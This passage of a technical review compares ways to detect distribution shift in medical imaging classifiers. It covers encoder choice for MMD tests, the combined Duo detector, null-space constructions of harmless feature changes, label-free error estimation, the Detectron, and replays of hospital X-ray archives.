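Roschewitz and colleagues kept the statistical test the same and changed the encoder. All five of their main encoders were 50-layer networks of the same design, and they differed only in training:

- One had random weights and no training.
- One had learned to name the objects in ImageNet, a large set of everyday photographs.
- One was the diagnostic model itself, without its final layer.
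- One was a self-supervised encoder trained on ImageNet without labels.
- One was a self-supervised encoder trained on the relevant type of medical image.

SimCLR, the method used to train the medical self-supervised encoders, creates two altered versions of each image, for example by cropping it differently, and trains the network to give them similar feature vectors while giving different images dissimilar ones. A network that has to distinguish thousands of similar mammograms probably needs details that a small autoencoder could leave out. However, a network trained to ignore an alteration, such as a change in contrast, could become less sensitive to a scanner that alters images in the same way.

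Roschewitz and colleagues reduced every encoder's features to 32 principal components before running the MMD test. PCA discards information here too, but it works on features that describe shapes and textures rather than on raw pixels, so a detail that is small in the image need not have a small variance.

They simulated shifts by resampling, which means drawing test images from an archive in new proportions. These are some examples:

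| Images and task | Prevalence shift | Covariate shift |
|---|---|---|
| Chest X-rays from Spain, pneumonia | Pneumonia rises from 4% to 20% | Women fall from 51% to 25%, or one of two scanners from 42% to 25% |
| Mammograms from the United States, breast density | The two extreme density classes rise from 7% to 15% each | The most common of six scanners falls from 79% to 55% |
| Retinal photographs from three countries, diabetic retinopathy | Prevalence falls from 78% to 65% | The largest of three collections falls from 87% to 65% |

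For each shift, the researchers drew 200 random test sets and counted how many raised an alarm. Each set contained 100 to 1,000 images or, for mammography, 50 to 250 exams.

With 250 exams, the output-based monitor detected only 25% of the acquisition shifts in mammography. All the feature-based monitors except the one with the random encoder detected at least 80%. On chest X-rays, the output-based monitor detected fewer than 5% of the changes in the proportion of women, no more than the expected rate of false alarms. It did significantly better on prevalence shifts than the feature-based monitors, which detected less than half of them on average. This makes sense because a rise in pneumonia directly raises the number of high predictions but changes only a small part of a few X-rays.

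Among the feature-based monitors, the self-supervised encoders were the most sensitive. With 250 X-rays, they detected an average of 85% of the changes in the proportion of women, and with 1,000 they detected all of them. On a second set of chest X-rays, neither the ImageNet object classifier nor the diagnostic model detected a fall in the proportion of women from 44% to 25%, even with large test sets. Roschewitz and colleagues explain that a diagnostic model's features mainly capture what matters for its task, so they may leave out other properties of the image.

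The encoder trained without labels on everyday photographs sometimes did better than the one trained on medical images, especially with small test sets, so a hospital may be able to use a freely available encoder instead of training one. The random encoder was weak on mammograms, although Rabanser and colleagues' untrained autoencoder had succeeded. Random features may be good enough to detect strong noise in tiny photographs but not a modest change in the mix of scanners.

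These shifts are probably harder to detect than a move to a new hospital, because every scanner in the test set also appears in the reference set. They can also change more than the variable they are named for. For example, if one scanner was in a clinic with older patients, changing its share would also change the mix of patient ages.

### A combined detector

Because tests on the outputs and on the image features detect different shifts, Roschewitz and colleagues combine them in a detector called Duo. It runs one Kolmogorov–Smirnov test for each class the diagnostic model predicts and one MMD test on features from a self-supervised encoder, then applies the Bonferroni correction to all the p-values. Breast density has four classes, so there are five tests, and Duo raises an alarm if any p-value is below 0.05/5 = 0.01.

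The stricter threshold made each test somewhat less sensitive, but combining the tests more than offset the loss. In Roschewitz and colleagues' conference version of the study, with test sets of 1,000 images, MMD with the ImageNet self-supervised encoder detected 65% of prevalence shifts on the Spanish chest X-rays, and all the scanner shifts and changes in the proportion of women. Its average across the three kinds of shift was 88%, compared with 60% for the outputs alone and close to 100% for Duo.

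Combining the tests gives a hospital one alarm for both kinds of evidence. This differs from the vote between monitoring layers that Badea and colleagues advise against, because Duo only tests whether something has changed, not whether the diagnoses have got worse.

### Telling the kinds of shift apart

As the theory section explained, after an alarm the software matches the reference set to the estimated new prevalence and repeats the feature test. This requires labels for the reference images but not for the new ones. If the features still differ, it also repeats the output test.

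| Image features after the adjustment | Model outputs | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| No significant difference | Not needed | Prevalence shift |
| Still different | Different before the adjustment but not after it | Prevalence and covariate shift |
| Still different | Any other result | Covariate shift |

In the conference version, the software correctly identified 91% of prevalence shifts, 87% of covariate shifts and 75% of mixed shifts with 500 images, or 250 mammography exams. In the longer version, which includes the second set of chest X-rays, it identified 85% of prevalence shifts at the same sample size and 95% with 1,000 images. With 1,000 images it also identified 85% of mixed shifts, though the rate ranged from 75% for changes in sex and prevalence on the Spanish X-rays to 100% on retinal photographs.

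With a small window, the feature test may miss a covariate shift, but the first row equates a non-significant result with no shift. If the test did miss one, the hospital would adjust the model's probabilities when the real problem was a scanner.

The second row can also be wrong. Suppose a new scanner makes all lungs look slightly whiter, which raises the model's pneumonia probabilities. The software may correct for this as if pneumonia had become more common, adding diseased X-rays to the reference set until the model's outputs on it resemble the new ones. The features would still differ, so the software would report a mixed shift even though prevalence had not changed. The software's high success rates show that this was not a frequent problem with the simulated shifts, but a scanner outside the archive might affect the outputs more strongly.

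None of the three conclusions covers concept shift. The method also can't distinguish a new scanner from a new group of patients. Roschewitz and colleagues suggest checking the metadata, the information stored with each image, such as the patient's age and sex and the type of scanner. But *CheXstray* points out that images can change while their metadata stays the same.

### Why the medical studies seem to disagree

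Roschewitz and colleagues summarise Koch and colleagues' study as showing that MMD was less accurate than output-based tests, but in their own study MMD was far better at detecting covariate shift. Differences between the two studies' encoders and shifts explain much of this conflict.

Koch and colleagues trained a new kernel on a limited number of small images for each comparison, and they suspect that researchers still need to learn how to train such kernels reliably. Roschewitz and colleagues used large encoders that were already trained. The weak results in the first study may therefore be due to the difficulty of training the kernel rather than a fault in MMD itself.

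The shifts also affected the diagnostic models differently. Other eye conditions can change a retinopathy model's predictions, so an output-based test can detect them, though MMD did equally well with 500 images. Changes in the mix of mammography scanners barely affected the density predictions, so the output-based test usually missed them.

Sex is a special case because a monitor's ability to detect a change in the proportion of women depends on the type of image. It can detect the change easily on chest X-rays, which show the outline of the breasts and the size of the chest, but hardly at all on retinal photographs, which have no visible sign of sex.

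### Small autoencoders and masked autoencoders

Roschewitz and colleagues tested RETFound, a large public encoder for retinal photographs, and found no significant difference between it and the other self-supervised encoders. They did not test a small reconstruction autoencoder like Seldon's. RETFound is a masked autoencoder, trained to rebuild hidden parts of each image from the visible parts. To fill in a hidden stretch of blood vessel, it must learn how vessels usually continue. A small autoencoder receives the whole image and only has to compress it, so RETFound's success is weak evidence of how well a 32-feature autoencoder would work.

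Rabanser and colleagues tested small autoencoders but no self-supervised encoders, and they used no medical images. The case for replacing a small autoencoder with a self-supervised encoder is therefore plausible but indirect. It rests on the mathematics of squared error, the finding that reconstruction training did not help on small photographs, and the strong results of self-supervised encoders on medical images.

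A hospital with two scanners can compare encoders on its own archive. It could keep 2,000 images as a reference set, draw 200 test sets of 500 images with a different mix of scanners, and count the alarms raised with each encoder. It should also draw 200 test sets with the original mix to measure false alarms. With 200 test sets, the margin of error on a detection rate is at most about 7 percentage points. The comparison requires a record of which scanner took each image, but no diagnoses.

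## Experiments on harm: does an alarm mean worse diagnoses?

A hospital that compares encoders on its own archive learns which one detects the most changes, but not which changes make diagnoses worse. To find that out, researchers need labels for the changed images so they can compare each alarm with the model's actual loss of accuracy. Badea and colleagues ran the most direct experiment of this kind and also constructed changes they knew to be harmless. Other groups have designed tests that should raise an alarm only when a model gets worse.

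### Two chest X-ray classifiers and 30 alterations

Badea and colleagues tested two public networks of the same design on chest X-rays from the NIH collection. One network was trained on the CheXpert collection and the other on MIMIC-CXR. They looked at five findings, such as an enlarged heart or fluid around the lungs. They first used 4,000 labelled NIH X-rays to correct the networks' probabilities, then kept 2,000 others as the reference set.

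Another 2,000 X-rays stood in for the incoming images. The researchers altered the whole set in ten ways, such as changing the brightness, adding noise, rotating the images or covering their centres. They applied each alteration at three strengths, producing 30 altered copies of the set. Because the patients and labels stayed the same, any difference in performance between a copy and the originals came from the alteration.

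The experiment compared two monitors. The feature-based monitor used the 1,024 features that each network computes for an X-ray just before its final layer, reduced to 64 principal components. The output-based monitor used the network's five raw scores, one per finding, before conversion to probabilities. Both monitors ran an approximate MMD test comparing 200 reference X-rays with 200 altered ones, using 999 random shuffles and a threshold of 0.05. On unaltered X-rays, each monitor raised one or two false alarms per 30 tests, close to the expected 5%.

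### A change that leaves every output the same

The final layer of each network computes its scores with the formula

z = Wh + b

where h is the list of 1,024 features, z is the list of scores, W is a table of weights and b is a list of constants. Some changes to the features cancel out in this formula. If δ is a change for which Wδ = 0, then

W(h + δ) + b = Wh + Wδ + b = Wh + b = z.

The set of all such changes is the null space of W. For example, take one score and three features, with z = 2h₁ − h₂ + 0h₃. Adding 1 to the first feature and 2 to the second changes the score by 2 − 2 = 0. The third feature can change by any amount without affecting the score, because its weight is zero.

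Real networks allow far more such changes. Five scores impose only five conditions on 1,024 features, so the null space has 1,019 dimensions. Badea and colleagues also built a stricter version that preserves all 18 of each network's outputs, including those for findings outside the study. Seven of these outputs, including nodule and mass, have weights of practically zero, so they never change. Preserving the other 11 leaves a null space of 1,013 dimensions.

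To construct a harmless change, the researchers started with v, the direction in which the reference features vary most, and removed the part of it that affects the outputs:

v_null = v − Wᵀ(WWᵀ)⁺Wv

Here ᵀ swaps the rows and columns of a table, and ⁺ is a generalised inverse, which works like division. In the small example, W = (2, −1, 0). If v = (1, 0, 0), then Wv = 2 and WWᵀ = 5, so the part to remove is 2/5 × (2, −1, 0) = (0.8, −0.4, 0). This leaves (0.2, 0.4, 0), which changes the score by 2 × 0.2 − 0.4 = 0.

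The researchers ran six tests, adding the harmless change to every X-ray's features at three sizes in each network. The feature-based monitor raised an alarm in all six and the output-based monitor in none. No output moved by more than about 4 × 10⁻¹⁴, which is rounding error, so every diagnosis stayed the same. The feature-based alarms were correct, since the features had changed, but a hospital that took them as a sign of worse diagnoses would have been wrong each time. The choice of direction made little difference. In 30 tests of a version that preserved only the five scores, the feature-based monitor detected every change along other directions, some of them random.

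Badea and colleagues made these changes by editing the features directly, and there may be no X-ray that would produce the edited values. However, the resulting MMD distances fell within the range that the altered X-rays produced. The altered X-rays also changed the features mostly in ways that did not affect the five scores. For a typical alteration, about 87% of the squared change in the features lay in the scores' null space. The remaining 13%, which did affect the scores, is still more than 25 times the share expected for a random direction.

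### A change outside the 64 components

Badea and colleagues also constructed a change that the feature-based monitor could not detect, by making it at right angles to all 64 principal components. The monitor raised no alarm in six tests. This is the same blind spot as in the earlier example of brightness and graininess, but in a real network.

The researchers took this change from the null space as well, so it was harmless. But a harmful change could go undetected in the same way. The 64 components leave out 960 directions, and if the final layer gives weight to any of them, a change there can alter the diagnoses without affecting the monitored features.

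In another of their experiments, a feature-based monitor missed shifts that made predictions worse. The researchers shifted all five scores by the same amount for every patient, using the smallest change in the features that would produce the shift. In two additional networks, which they tested later, the feature-based monitor missed all six of these shifts. The output-based monitor detected the four larger ones, all of which worsened the Brier score. In the original two networks, however, the feature-based monitor detected five of the six shifts and the output-based monitor only three. Neither monitor is therefore always more sensitive, even when the change is aimed at the outputs.

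### Alarms on almost every alteration

Two networks and 30 alterations gave 60 tests on altered X-rays. The feature-based monitor raised an alarm in 97% of them and the output-based monitor in 52%. Even at the lowest alteration strength, the feature-based monitor raised an alarm in 90% of tests.

A monitor that reacts to nearly everything can't separate harmful alterations from harmless ones. In 22 of the 60 tests, the alteration lowered the calibration error. Since the feature-based monitor missed only two alterations in total, it must have raised an alarm for at least 20 of these 22 improvements.

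### Which signals predicted the damage

The distance that triggers an alarm might also show how much performance will drop. Badea and colleagues tested this by fitting a simple formula that converts a monitoring signal into a predicted loss of performance. They fitted it on nine kinds of alteration in one network, then used it to predict the loss from the tenth kind in the other network. As a baseline, they always predicted the average loss from the nine kinds. The table gives each signal's average prediction error divided by the baseline's, so a value below 1 means the signal predicted the loss better than the baseline did.

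| Signal | Brier score | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Change in average probabilities | 0.46 | 1.63 |
| Change in average raw scores | 0.71 | 0.93 |
| MMD on probabilities | 0.85 | 0.59 |
| MMD on raw scores | 0.88 | 0.59 |
| Change in average features | 1.04 | 0.60 |
| MMD on features | 1.11 | 0.57 |

For the Brier score, the change in average probabilities was the best predictor, with an average error of 0.0068, compared with 0.0148 for the baseline. After correction for multiple comparisons, three of the output signals beat both this baseline and a second one based on the strength of the alteration, but neither feature signal did.

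For AUROC, the ranking reversed. MMD on the features had the lowest error, and the change in average probabilities did much worse than the baseline.

The arithmetic of the two measures explains part of the reversal. Suppose a model's probabilities are correct on average and an alteration raises every one of them by d. With p as the original probability and y as the outcome, the Brier score then changes by

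2d × (average p − average y) + d² = d².

Raising every predicted probability by 0.1 therefore adds 0.01 to the Brier score, and the rise is directly visible in the average probability. The AUROC does not change, because the ranking stays the same. A change that scrambled the ranking but kept the average would lower the AUROC without triggering a monitor of average probabilities.

The advantage of features for AUROC is weaker than the ranking suggests. MMD on the outputs did almost as well, with ratios of 0.59 against 0.57, and the researchers ran no significance tests on the AUROC results. The safer conclusion is that a hospital has to choose a performance measure before choosing a signal.

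### Limits of the chest X-ray experiment

The alterations are simple image edits, and a new hospital may differ in other ways. *Counterfactual Stress Testing for Image Classification Models* (2026) compares simple edits with more elaborate ones that simulate a change of scanner or patient group. On chest X-rays, performance changes under the elaborate edits correlated at 0.93 with those under real shifts, compared with 0.30 for the best simple edit. The 97% and 52% in Badea and colleagues' experiment are therefore a poor guide to how often the two monitors would raise an alarm at real hospitals.

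The two networks were also weak. The researchers had required an average AUROC of at least 0.75 on the NIH X-rays, but the networks scored 0.733 and 0.714. The researchers kept both, disclosed the decision and limited their claims to what the monitors measure. The two additional networks scored 0.765 and 0.772. On these, the feature-based monitor detected 57 of 60 alterations and again all six harmless changes, while the output-based monitor again detected none of them.

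But the additional networks also weaken the main finding that features can't predict Brier harm. In them, both feature signals predicted the Brier loss better than the baseline, with ratios of 0.54 and 0.59, although the change in average probabilities still predicted it best, with a ratio of 0.40. This finding therefore depends much more on the choice of network than the harmless-change result, which follows from algebra and should hold for any network with a final layer of this kind.

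Finally, the monitor used principal components of the classifier's own features instead of an autoencoder. The null-space formula doesn't apply to an autoencoder's features, because they never enter the classifier. An autoencoder's alarms are probably even less closely related to harm, because it is trained without the diagnosis, but Badea and colleagues did not test one.

### Two new hospitals and one loss of accuracy

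*Detecting Performance Degradation under Data Shift in Pathology Vision-Language Model* tests the same distinction on data from real hospitals, the Camelyon17 tissue patches. Its model, PathGen-CLIP, was trained on 1.6 million pathology images paired with text, none of them from Camelyon17. The model classifies a patch by comparing how well the image matches written descriptions of a tumour patch and a normal patch.

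The study used patches from the three training hospitals as the reference set and compared them with 20 batches of 5,000 patches from each of the other two hospitals. For both of these hospitals, the MMD was about 25 times as large as it was between batches from the training hospitals. But the AUROC fell by about 0.25 at the fourth hospital and rose by 0.03 to 0.06 at the fifth.

Koh and colleagues' baseline network lost the most accuracy at the fifth hospital, 23 points compared with 8 at the fourth. The other model lost none there. Seldon's monitor would have raised the same alarm for both models, because it doesn't use the diagnostic model.

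The study therefore adds a measure of the model's confidence. If p is the predicted probability of a tumour, the index is

confidence = 2 × average of |p − 0.5|.

A probability of 0.9 or 0.1 contributes 0.8 to the average, and a probability of 0.55 contributes 0.1. The index fell by about 0.05 to 0.06 in every batch from the fourth hospital and rose by about 0.09 to 0.12 at the fifth. A second index, based on entropy, showed the same pattern.

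The confidence index moved in the same direction as the AUROC in all 40 batches. But these batches come from only two hospitals, so they amount to about two independent observations. An index that rose or fell at random at each hospital would match the AUROC's direction at both one time in four.

The index would not trigger an alarm if the model became confidently wrong. Suppose a new stain led the model to give every patch a tumour probability of 0.95. The index would be 0.9, near its maximum, although half the answers in a balanced batch would be wrong. *Distance Matters For Improving Performance Estimation Under Covariate Shift* (Roschewitz, 2023) gives a reason to expect such cases. A classifier's confidence can reflect uncertainty between overlapping classes, but it poorly captures errors caused by types of image that were absent from the training data.

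### Estimating errors from confidence

A hospital usually wants to know how many cases a model misses and how many of its alerts are false, but a confidence index can't measure either. Flühmann, Bissoto and colleagues (2025) estimate both without labels in *Label-free estimation of clinically relevant performance metrics under distribution shifts*. Their best method extends Garg and colleagues' average thresholded confidence by treating flagged and unflagged images separately.

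Suppose 80% of the X-rays a model flagged during validation showed the disease. The software finds the confidence level that 80% of those flagged X-rays exceed. At the new hospital, the model flags 100 of 1,000 X-rays, and only 70 of them exceed this level, so the software estimates 70 correct alerts and 30 false ones. The same procedure on the 900 unflagged X-rays might give 882 correct results and 18 missed cases. The estimated sensitivity is then 70/(70 + 18), or about 80%.

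Flühmann and colleagues tested several such methods on three public collections of chest X-rays. For each collection, they trained separate classifiers to detect fluid around the lungs, an enlarged heart and a collapsed lung. The methods' estimates of accuracy were off by an average of 0.7 percentage points on the collection a classifier was trained on and about 5 points on the other two. A 5-point error could hide much of a loss like the 8-point one at the fourth Camelyon17 hospital.

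The researchers also tested the methods on a classifier that had been given a deliberate shortcut. They added two white vertical bars to some X-rays. In 80% of the training images, the bars matched the diagnosis, appearing on diseased patients and not on healthy ones, so the classifier could use the bars instead of the lungs. When the researchers made mismatched X-rays more common in the test set, performance fell. The methods' estimates of performance fell too, but by less, so a hospital relying on them would have underestimated the drop.

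Changes in prevalence caused more serious failures. The researchers varied the share of patients with fluid around the lungs, originally 38%, from 5% to 95%, and none of the methods estimated all the measures well. In the earlier example of falling prevalence, the share of correct alerts dropped from 50% to about 16%. If the model is equally confident about all the X-rays it flags, its average confidence stays the same, so a method that relies on that average would still estimate 50%.

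An alarm based on these estimates could therefore fail to go off when the disease becomes rarer and false alerts increase, or when the model makes new mistakes with high confidence. Flühmann and colleagues recommend running a shift detector alongside the estimates and identifying the type of shift. A feature-based alarm is useful here because it can warn a hospital that the assumptions behind its error estimates may no longer hold.

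### Training a second model to find likely errors

Confidence is only one possible sign of an error. In *Sequential Harmful Shift Detection Without Labels*, Amoukou, Bewley and colleagues (2024) train a second model to predict the first model's errors. Predicting errors may be easier than making the diagnosis. If a pneumonia model does badly on X-rays from portable machines, the second model only has to recognise portable X-rays.

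The second model's error estimates can be inaccurate, as long as they are usually higher for images with larger errors. Amoukou and colleagues use labelled data to choose two cut-offs, one that defines a large error and one above which the second model flags an image. They search for the pair that catches the largest share of large errors while keeping false flags to at most 20% of all flags.

Suppose the second model flags 100 of 1,000 labelled images, and 80 of them have large errors. In live use, it flags 200 of every 1,000 images. If there are still at most 20 false flags per 1,000 images, at least 180 of the flagged images have large errors, up from 80. The monitor raises an alarm when the share of flagged images rises by more than a margin for chance plus any increase the hospital has decided to tolerate.

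If the rate of false flags doesn't rise, the method limits the probability of ever raising a false alarm. This is a stronger guarantee than an expected run time, under which a false alarm is certain eventually. In the experiments, the assumption that the rate doesn't rise held about half the time. When it failed, the rate usually rose by less than one percentage point.

Amoukou and colleagues tested the method mainly on tables of data, such as house prices and a health survey. They removed some groups from the training data and then gradually reintroduced them. The second models explained at most about a quarter of the variation in the errors, but the monitor still detected 83% of the harmful shifts, and 11% of its alarms were false. A simpler monitor that tracked the average predicted error detected 67%, with 41% false alarms. On US census data from different states and years, the new method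 detected only 48% of harmful shifts, but 2% of its alarms were false.

The evidence for images is thinner. In one experiment, the researchers trained a network on photographs of celebrities. The network did badly on men with blond hair, and the researchers then made photographs of such men more common. The signal from the predicted errors stayed fairly close to the signal from the true errors. None of their experiments used medical images. Badea and colleagues tried a simplified version of the method on their chest X-rays, and it predicted Brier harm no better than the baseline. But their second model explained only 6% to 8% of the variation in errors, and they warn against treating the result as a fair test of the method.

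The monitor would not raise an alarm if a new hospital caused a new kind of error. For example, a second model that has learned that blurred X-rays lead to mistakes may not flag sharp X-rays with an unfamiliar texture, even if the first model misreads them.

It can also react slowly, because it averages over all images since monitoring began. Suppose it has flagged 10% of the first 10,000 images and then starts flagging 20% of new ones. If an alarm requires the overall average to reach 12%, the alarm will come after another 2,500 images. At a hospital with 100 images a day, that takes 25 days, so a two-week fault would not trigger an alarm.

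### Training models to disagree

Ginsberg, Liang and Krishnan (2022), in *A Learning Based Hypothesis Test for Harmful Covariate Shift*, ask whether the training data still determine the right answer for the new images. If they do, any network that performs well on the training data should give much the same answers. If they don't, it should be easy to train a network that performs equally well on the old images but contradicts the deployed model on the new ones. Their test, the Detectron, tries to train such networks:

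1. The software copies the deployed classifier and continues to train it on the original labelled images and the new unlabelled ones. It rewards the copy for correct answers on the old images and for contradicting the deployed classifier on the new ones.
2. It gives each of n new images a weight of 1/(n + 1). Contradicting the classifier on all of them then counts for less than getting one more old image right. Training also stops if performance on held-out old images falls by more than 5%.
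3. It sets aside the new images on which the copy disagrees and trains another copy on the rest, up to a total of five copies.
4. It calculates the share of new images on which at least one copy disagreed.
5. It compares this share with the results of 100 earlier runs on unseen images from the original source, and raises an alarm if the share is higher than in 95% of those runs.

With two classes, the training loss for a copy g of the deployed classifier f is proportional to

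Σ over old images of ℓ(g(x), true label) + 1/(n + 1) × Σ over new images of ℓ(g(x), opposite of f(x))

where ℓ is the usual penalty for a wrong answer.

Ginsberg and colleagues tested the Detectron on Camelyon17 with 100 random sets of shifted patches at each sample size. A second version of the Detectron measures the uncertainty of the combined predictions of the classifier and its copies. The table gives the detection rates of both versions and three other tests, all at a 5% false-alarm rate.

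| Test | 10 patches | 20 patches | 50 patches |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detectron, disagreement | 97% | 100% | 96% |
| Detectron, uncertainty | 97% | 100% | 100% |
| MMD with a trained kernel | 42% | 62% | 69% |
| Classifier that separates old from new | 11% | 59% | 59% |
| Kolmogorov–Smirnov tests on model outputs | 16% | 38% | 87% |

The advantage was largest with 10 patches, far fewer than most monitors need. When the shift was subtler, between two sets of small photographs from slightly different sources, the disagreement version detected it 37% of the time with 10 images and 83% of the time with 50.

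These rates show that the Detectron is sensitive, but not that it separates harmful shifts from harmless ones, because every shift in the comparison came with a substantial loss of performance. The fifth Camelyon17 hospital would make a better test with the pathology vision-language model, since the images there changed a great deal without making that model worse. There is some evidence that disagreement is linked to errors, since on the small photographs the copies tended to disagree first on images that the deployed classifier had got wrong.

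Amoukou and colleagues argue that a harmless shift can also set off the Detectron. If the new images lie far from the old ones, a flexible network can find a rule that fits the old images and contradicts the deployed classifier on the new ones, even when the classifier labels all of them correctly. In their comparison on the health survey, the Detectron detected 98% of harmful shifts in the largest batches, but 60% of its alarms were false. Their own method detected 74%, with 4% false alarms.

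That comparison may be unfair to the Detectron. Before any shift had begun, it raised an alarm in 1,126 of 1,700 tests (66%) on batches of 100 records, although its calibration should keep this rate near 5%. The calibration apparently failed in this set-up, so the 60% may be a poor guide to how a correctly calibrated Detectron performs.

The test also takes a lot of computing. Calibration requires up to 500 trained copies for each window size, although engineers can do this before the model goes into use. Each new window then needs up to five more.

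The Detectron assumes covariate shift, so it would not raise an alarm if the images stayed the same but the correct diagnoses changed. Ginsberg and colleagues add that it may miss a harmful shift if the deployed model is too simple. Suppose a model flags pneumonia whenever one measure of lung whiteness exceeds a cut-off. A copy of the same type can give different answers on the new X-rays only by moving the cut-off, which would make it less accurate on the old ones. The copies would then keep giving the same answers as the model, even if the new scanner had made every healthy lung look white.

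## Replays of hospital archives: monitors tested on past clinical data

In a replay, researchers feed a monitor dated images from an archive in the order the hospital took them. Unlike the X-rays that Badea and colleagues artificially made brighter, noisier or crooked, these images contain real changes as they originally occurred, often several at once. The daily number of images also varies with the number of patients. If the archive has labels, researchers can compare the alarms with the model's accuracy in the same weeks. Large natural changes are rare, though, so most replay studies add artificial ones, and some rely on them entirely.

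### COVID-19 at an Ontario hospital system

Kore and colleagues used 239,235 chest X-rays from 78,542 adults at Trillium Health Partners, a three-site hospital system in Mississauga, Ontario. The X-rays date from 2016 to 2020 and cover the first wave of COVID-19. The model was a classifier that gives each X-ray a probability for each of 14 findings. The researchers had fine-tuned it on 10,000 X-rays from the first half of 2016.

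They compared three monitors, all based on the MMD test. The first used 512 features from an autoencoder trained on four public collections of chest X-rays, none of them from Trillium. The second used the classifier's 14 outputs. The third normalised both sets of numbers and joined them into one vector of 526.

For the pandemic replay, the researchers drew 500 X-rays from each of two 30-day periods separated by a 30-day gap, then moved both periods forward through the archive. They lengthened a period when too few patients came to provide 500 X-rays.

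Because of the pandemic, hazy patches in both lungs, rare before March 2020, became common on the X-rays, and patients with other complaints stayed away. The combined monitor detected the arrival of COVID-19 and the end of the first wave, but with a delay. Some delay is unavoidable in this set-up, because a 30-day period that begins before an outbreak still contains many ordinary X-rays.

The classifier's AUROC, averaged over the 14 findings, stayed stable throughout. Kore and colleagues conclude that tracking performance is a poor way to detect drift. But the stable AUROC also means that the alarm was triggered by a change in the images that did no visible harm to the diagnoses, at least for these findings. COVID-19 was not one of the 14, so the AUROC doesn't measure how well the classifier handled the new disease.

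An average over many findings can also hide a drop in the score for one of them. When the researchers simulated a shift towards one of the hospital sites, the average scores changed by less than 3%, while the scores for single findings moved more. Tracking each finding separately would catch more changes, but Kore and colleagues found the curves for single findings very noisy.

They also describe how a regular check with labels can miss a rise in false alerts. Suppose a hospital labels alerts from 90 men and 10 women every month, and 10% of the men's alerts and 20% of the women's are false. The check gives a false-alert rate of 11%. If women later make up 90% of patients, the true rate rises to 19%, but a check that still samples 90 men and 10 women will still give 11%. With a drift alarm, the hospital would know to change its sample.

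### Simulated changes in patient mix

In further experiments, Kore and colleagues compared a representative set of 4,000 X-rays with a second set of 4,000 in which they had replaced some X-rays with ones from a single group, such as men. A "40% increase" in male patients means that 40% of the second set came only from men and the rest from all patients. If half of all patients are men, this raises the proportion of men from 50% to 70%. The researchers replaced between 5% and 50% of the X-rays and repeated each test ten times.

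The table gives the replacement at which the combined monitor detected each change. The last column follows from the first two.

| Group | Share in the archive | Replacement needed | Resulting share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aged 18–35 | 6% | 5% | 11% |
| Aged 65 and over | 62% | 30% | 73% |
| Inpatients | 57% | 30% | 70% |
| Men | 50% (assumed) | 40% | 70% |

Part of this inequality is arithmetic, because replacing 5% of the set adds almost 5 percentage points to the youngest group's share but only 2 points to that of the oldest, which already supplied most of the X-rays. But the monitor detected a rise in older patients only when it reached 11 points, more than twice the rise it detected in younger patients. Rarity doesn't explain the rest, since the monitor detected a rise in inpatients more easily than a rise in outpatients, even though outpatients made up only 19% of the archive. Kore and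 colleagues could not find the cause, and they warn that such a monitor may protect some groups of patients better than others.

The autoencoder's 512 features added little to the combined monitor. The combination was usually more sensitive than the autoencoder alone, but the 14 outputs alone did nearly as well as the combination. This seems to conflict with Roschewitz and colleagues' experiments, in which the output-based monitor missed changes in the proportion of women. But their chest X-ray model predicted only pneumonia, while 14 outputs that cover the heart, the lungs and any medical devices describe an X-ray much more fully.

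### Why 4,000 X-rays were barely enough

Kore and colleagues then varied the number of X-rays while adding more and more men. With 500 X-rays per set, the p-value never fell below 0.1. With 4,000, it fell below 0.05 only at the 40% increase. The archive holds about 130 usable X-rays per day, so Trillium would need a month to collect 4,000, and a hospital with 20 a day would need more than six months.

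Seldon's monitor detected the new Camelyon17 hospital after only about 13 patches. The main difference from Trillium is that every patch came from a new site with its own staining, while Trillium's extra men looked like the men already in the reference set.

Raising the share of men from 50% to 70% shifts the mixture by 0.2, so the squared MMD is only 0.2² = 4% of D, its value between X-rays of men only and X-rays of women only. The same reduction applies when one scanner in five is altered. Chance variation in the estimate shrinks roughly in proportion to the number of images, so a signal 25 times weaker needs about 25 times as many images. By this estimate, detecting a complete switch from women to men would need about 4,000/25 = 160 X-rays.

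The same calculation explains the failure with 500 X-rays. Even the largest increase, 50%, gives a signal of 0.25² × D. Relative to chance, that signal with 500 X-rays is about a fifth as strong as the weakest signal detectable with 4,000.

The gap between 160 X-rays and 13 patches has other causes. A new stain changes the colour of the whole patch, while a patient's sex mainly alters the outline of the chest, and many men and women have similar X-rays. Seldon's monitor was also set to tolerate more false alarms.

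These slower figures are a better guide than the 13 patches for partial changes after a model arrives at a new hospital. The pandemic falls somewhere in between. The monitor detected it with 500 X-rays per period, so the pandemic must have changed the X-rays more than the added men did.

### CheXstray's combined score

*CheXstray* uses image features, predictions and each X-ray's metadata, including the view direction, machine manufacturer and exposure. It combines these into one score, so staff do not have to follow dozens of curves.

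The researchers tested it on the Spanish PadChest archive, which keeps the order of its examinations. They trained the classifier's final layers on 63,699 X-rays from 2007 to 2012, used 15,267 from 2013 as the reference set, and replayed 11,509 from 2014. Every day, the software compares the latest 30 days with the reference:

1. It measures how far each item has moved. For numbers, such as age or one autoencoder feature, it uses the Kolmogorov–Smirnov gap. For categories, such as sex, it uses a chi-squared statistic, which compares the counts in each category with the expected ones.
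2. It subtracts the item's average movement in 2013 and divides by its standard deviation, so that all items have the same scale.
3. It multiplies each result by a weight and adds them up. An item gets a large weight if its movements went along with changes in AUROC during a calibration period.

If an item usually moves by 0.05 with a standard deviation of 0.01, a movement of 0.09 counts as 4 before weighting. The researchers reverse the sign, so a lower score means less similarity to the reference set.

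The weights require labels only once, from the reference year. Because the classifier did well throughout 2013, the researchers had to add X-rays that were hard to classify so that they would have some poor results for the correlation.

One experiment added side-view X-rays to the stream, although the classifier had trained only on frontal ones. The classifier's AUROC fell from above 0.9 to about 0.85, and the score fell to about −4. With the frontal X-rays removed, the AUROC dropped to about 0.75 and the score to about −8. The match is impressive, but view direction is one of the metadata items, so the score could have moved even if the autoencoder contributed nothing.

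In another experiment, the researchers left out the metadata and relied on the autoencoder and the predictions. They added three children's X-rays from another collection for every original X-ray. The score fell sharply but the AUROC for pneumonia fell much less, so the score overstated the loss in performance. An alarm would still be useful at a hospital whose model is approved only for adults. The experiment can't separate the effect of the children's age from that of the change of source.

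In a third experiment, the researchers filled the stream with difficult X-rays: diseased ones with low predictions and healthy ones with high predictions. Both the AUROC and the score fell further as the selection got harder. Some of this agreement is built in, because the researchers chose the X-rays by their predictions, which the score also uses, and had set the score's weights with X-rays chosen in a similar way. Without weights, the score hardly distinguished the harder streams from the easier one.

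The unaltered stream from 2014 showed no visible fall in AUROC, so the archive contained no natural drop in performance for the score to predict. The archive also began switching from software labels to radiologist labels in early 2014, just as the replay started.

### MMC+ and the pandemic in Massachusetts

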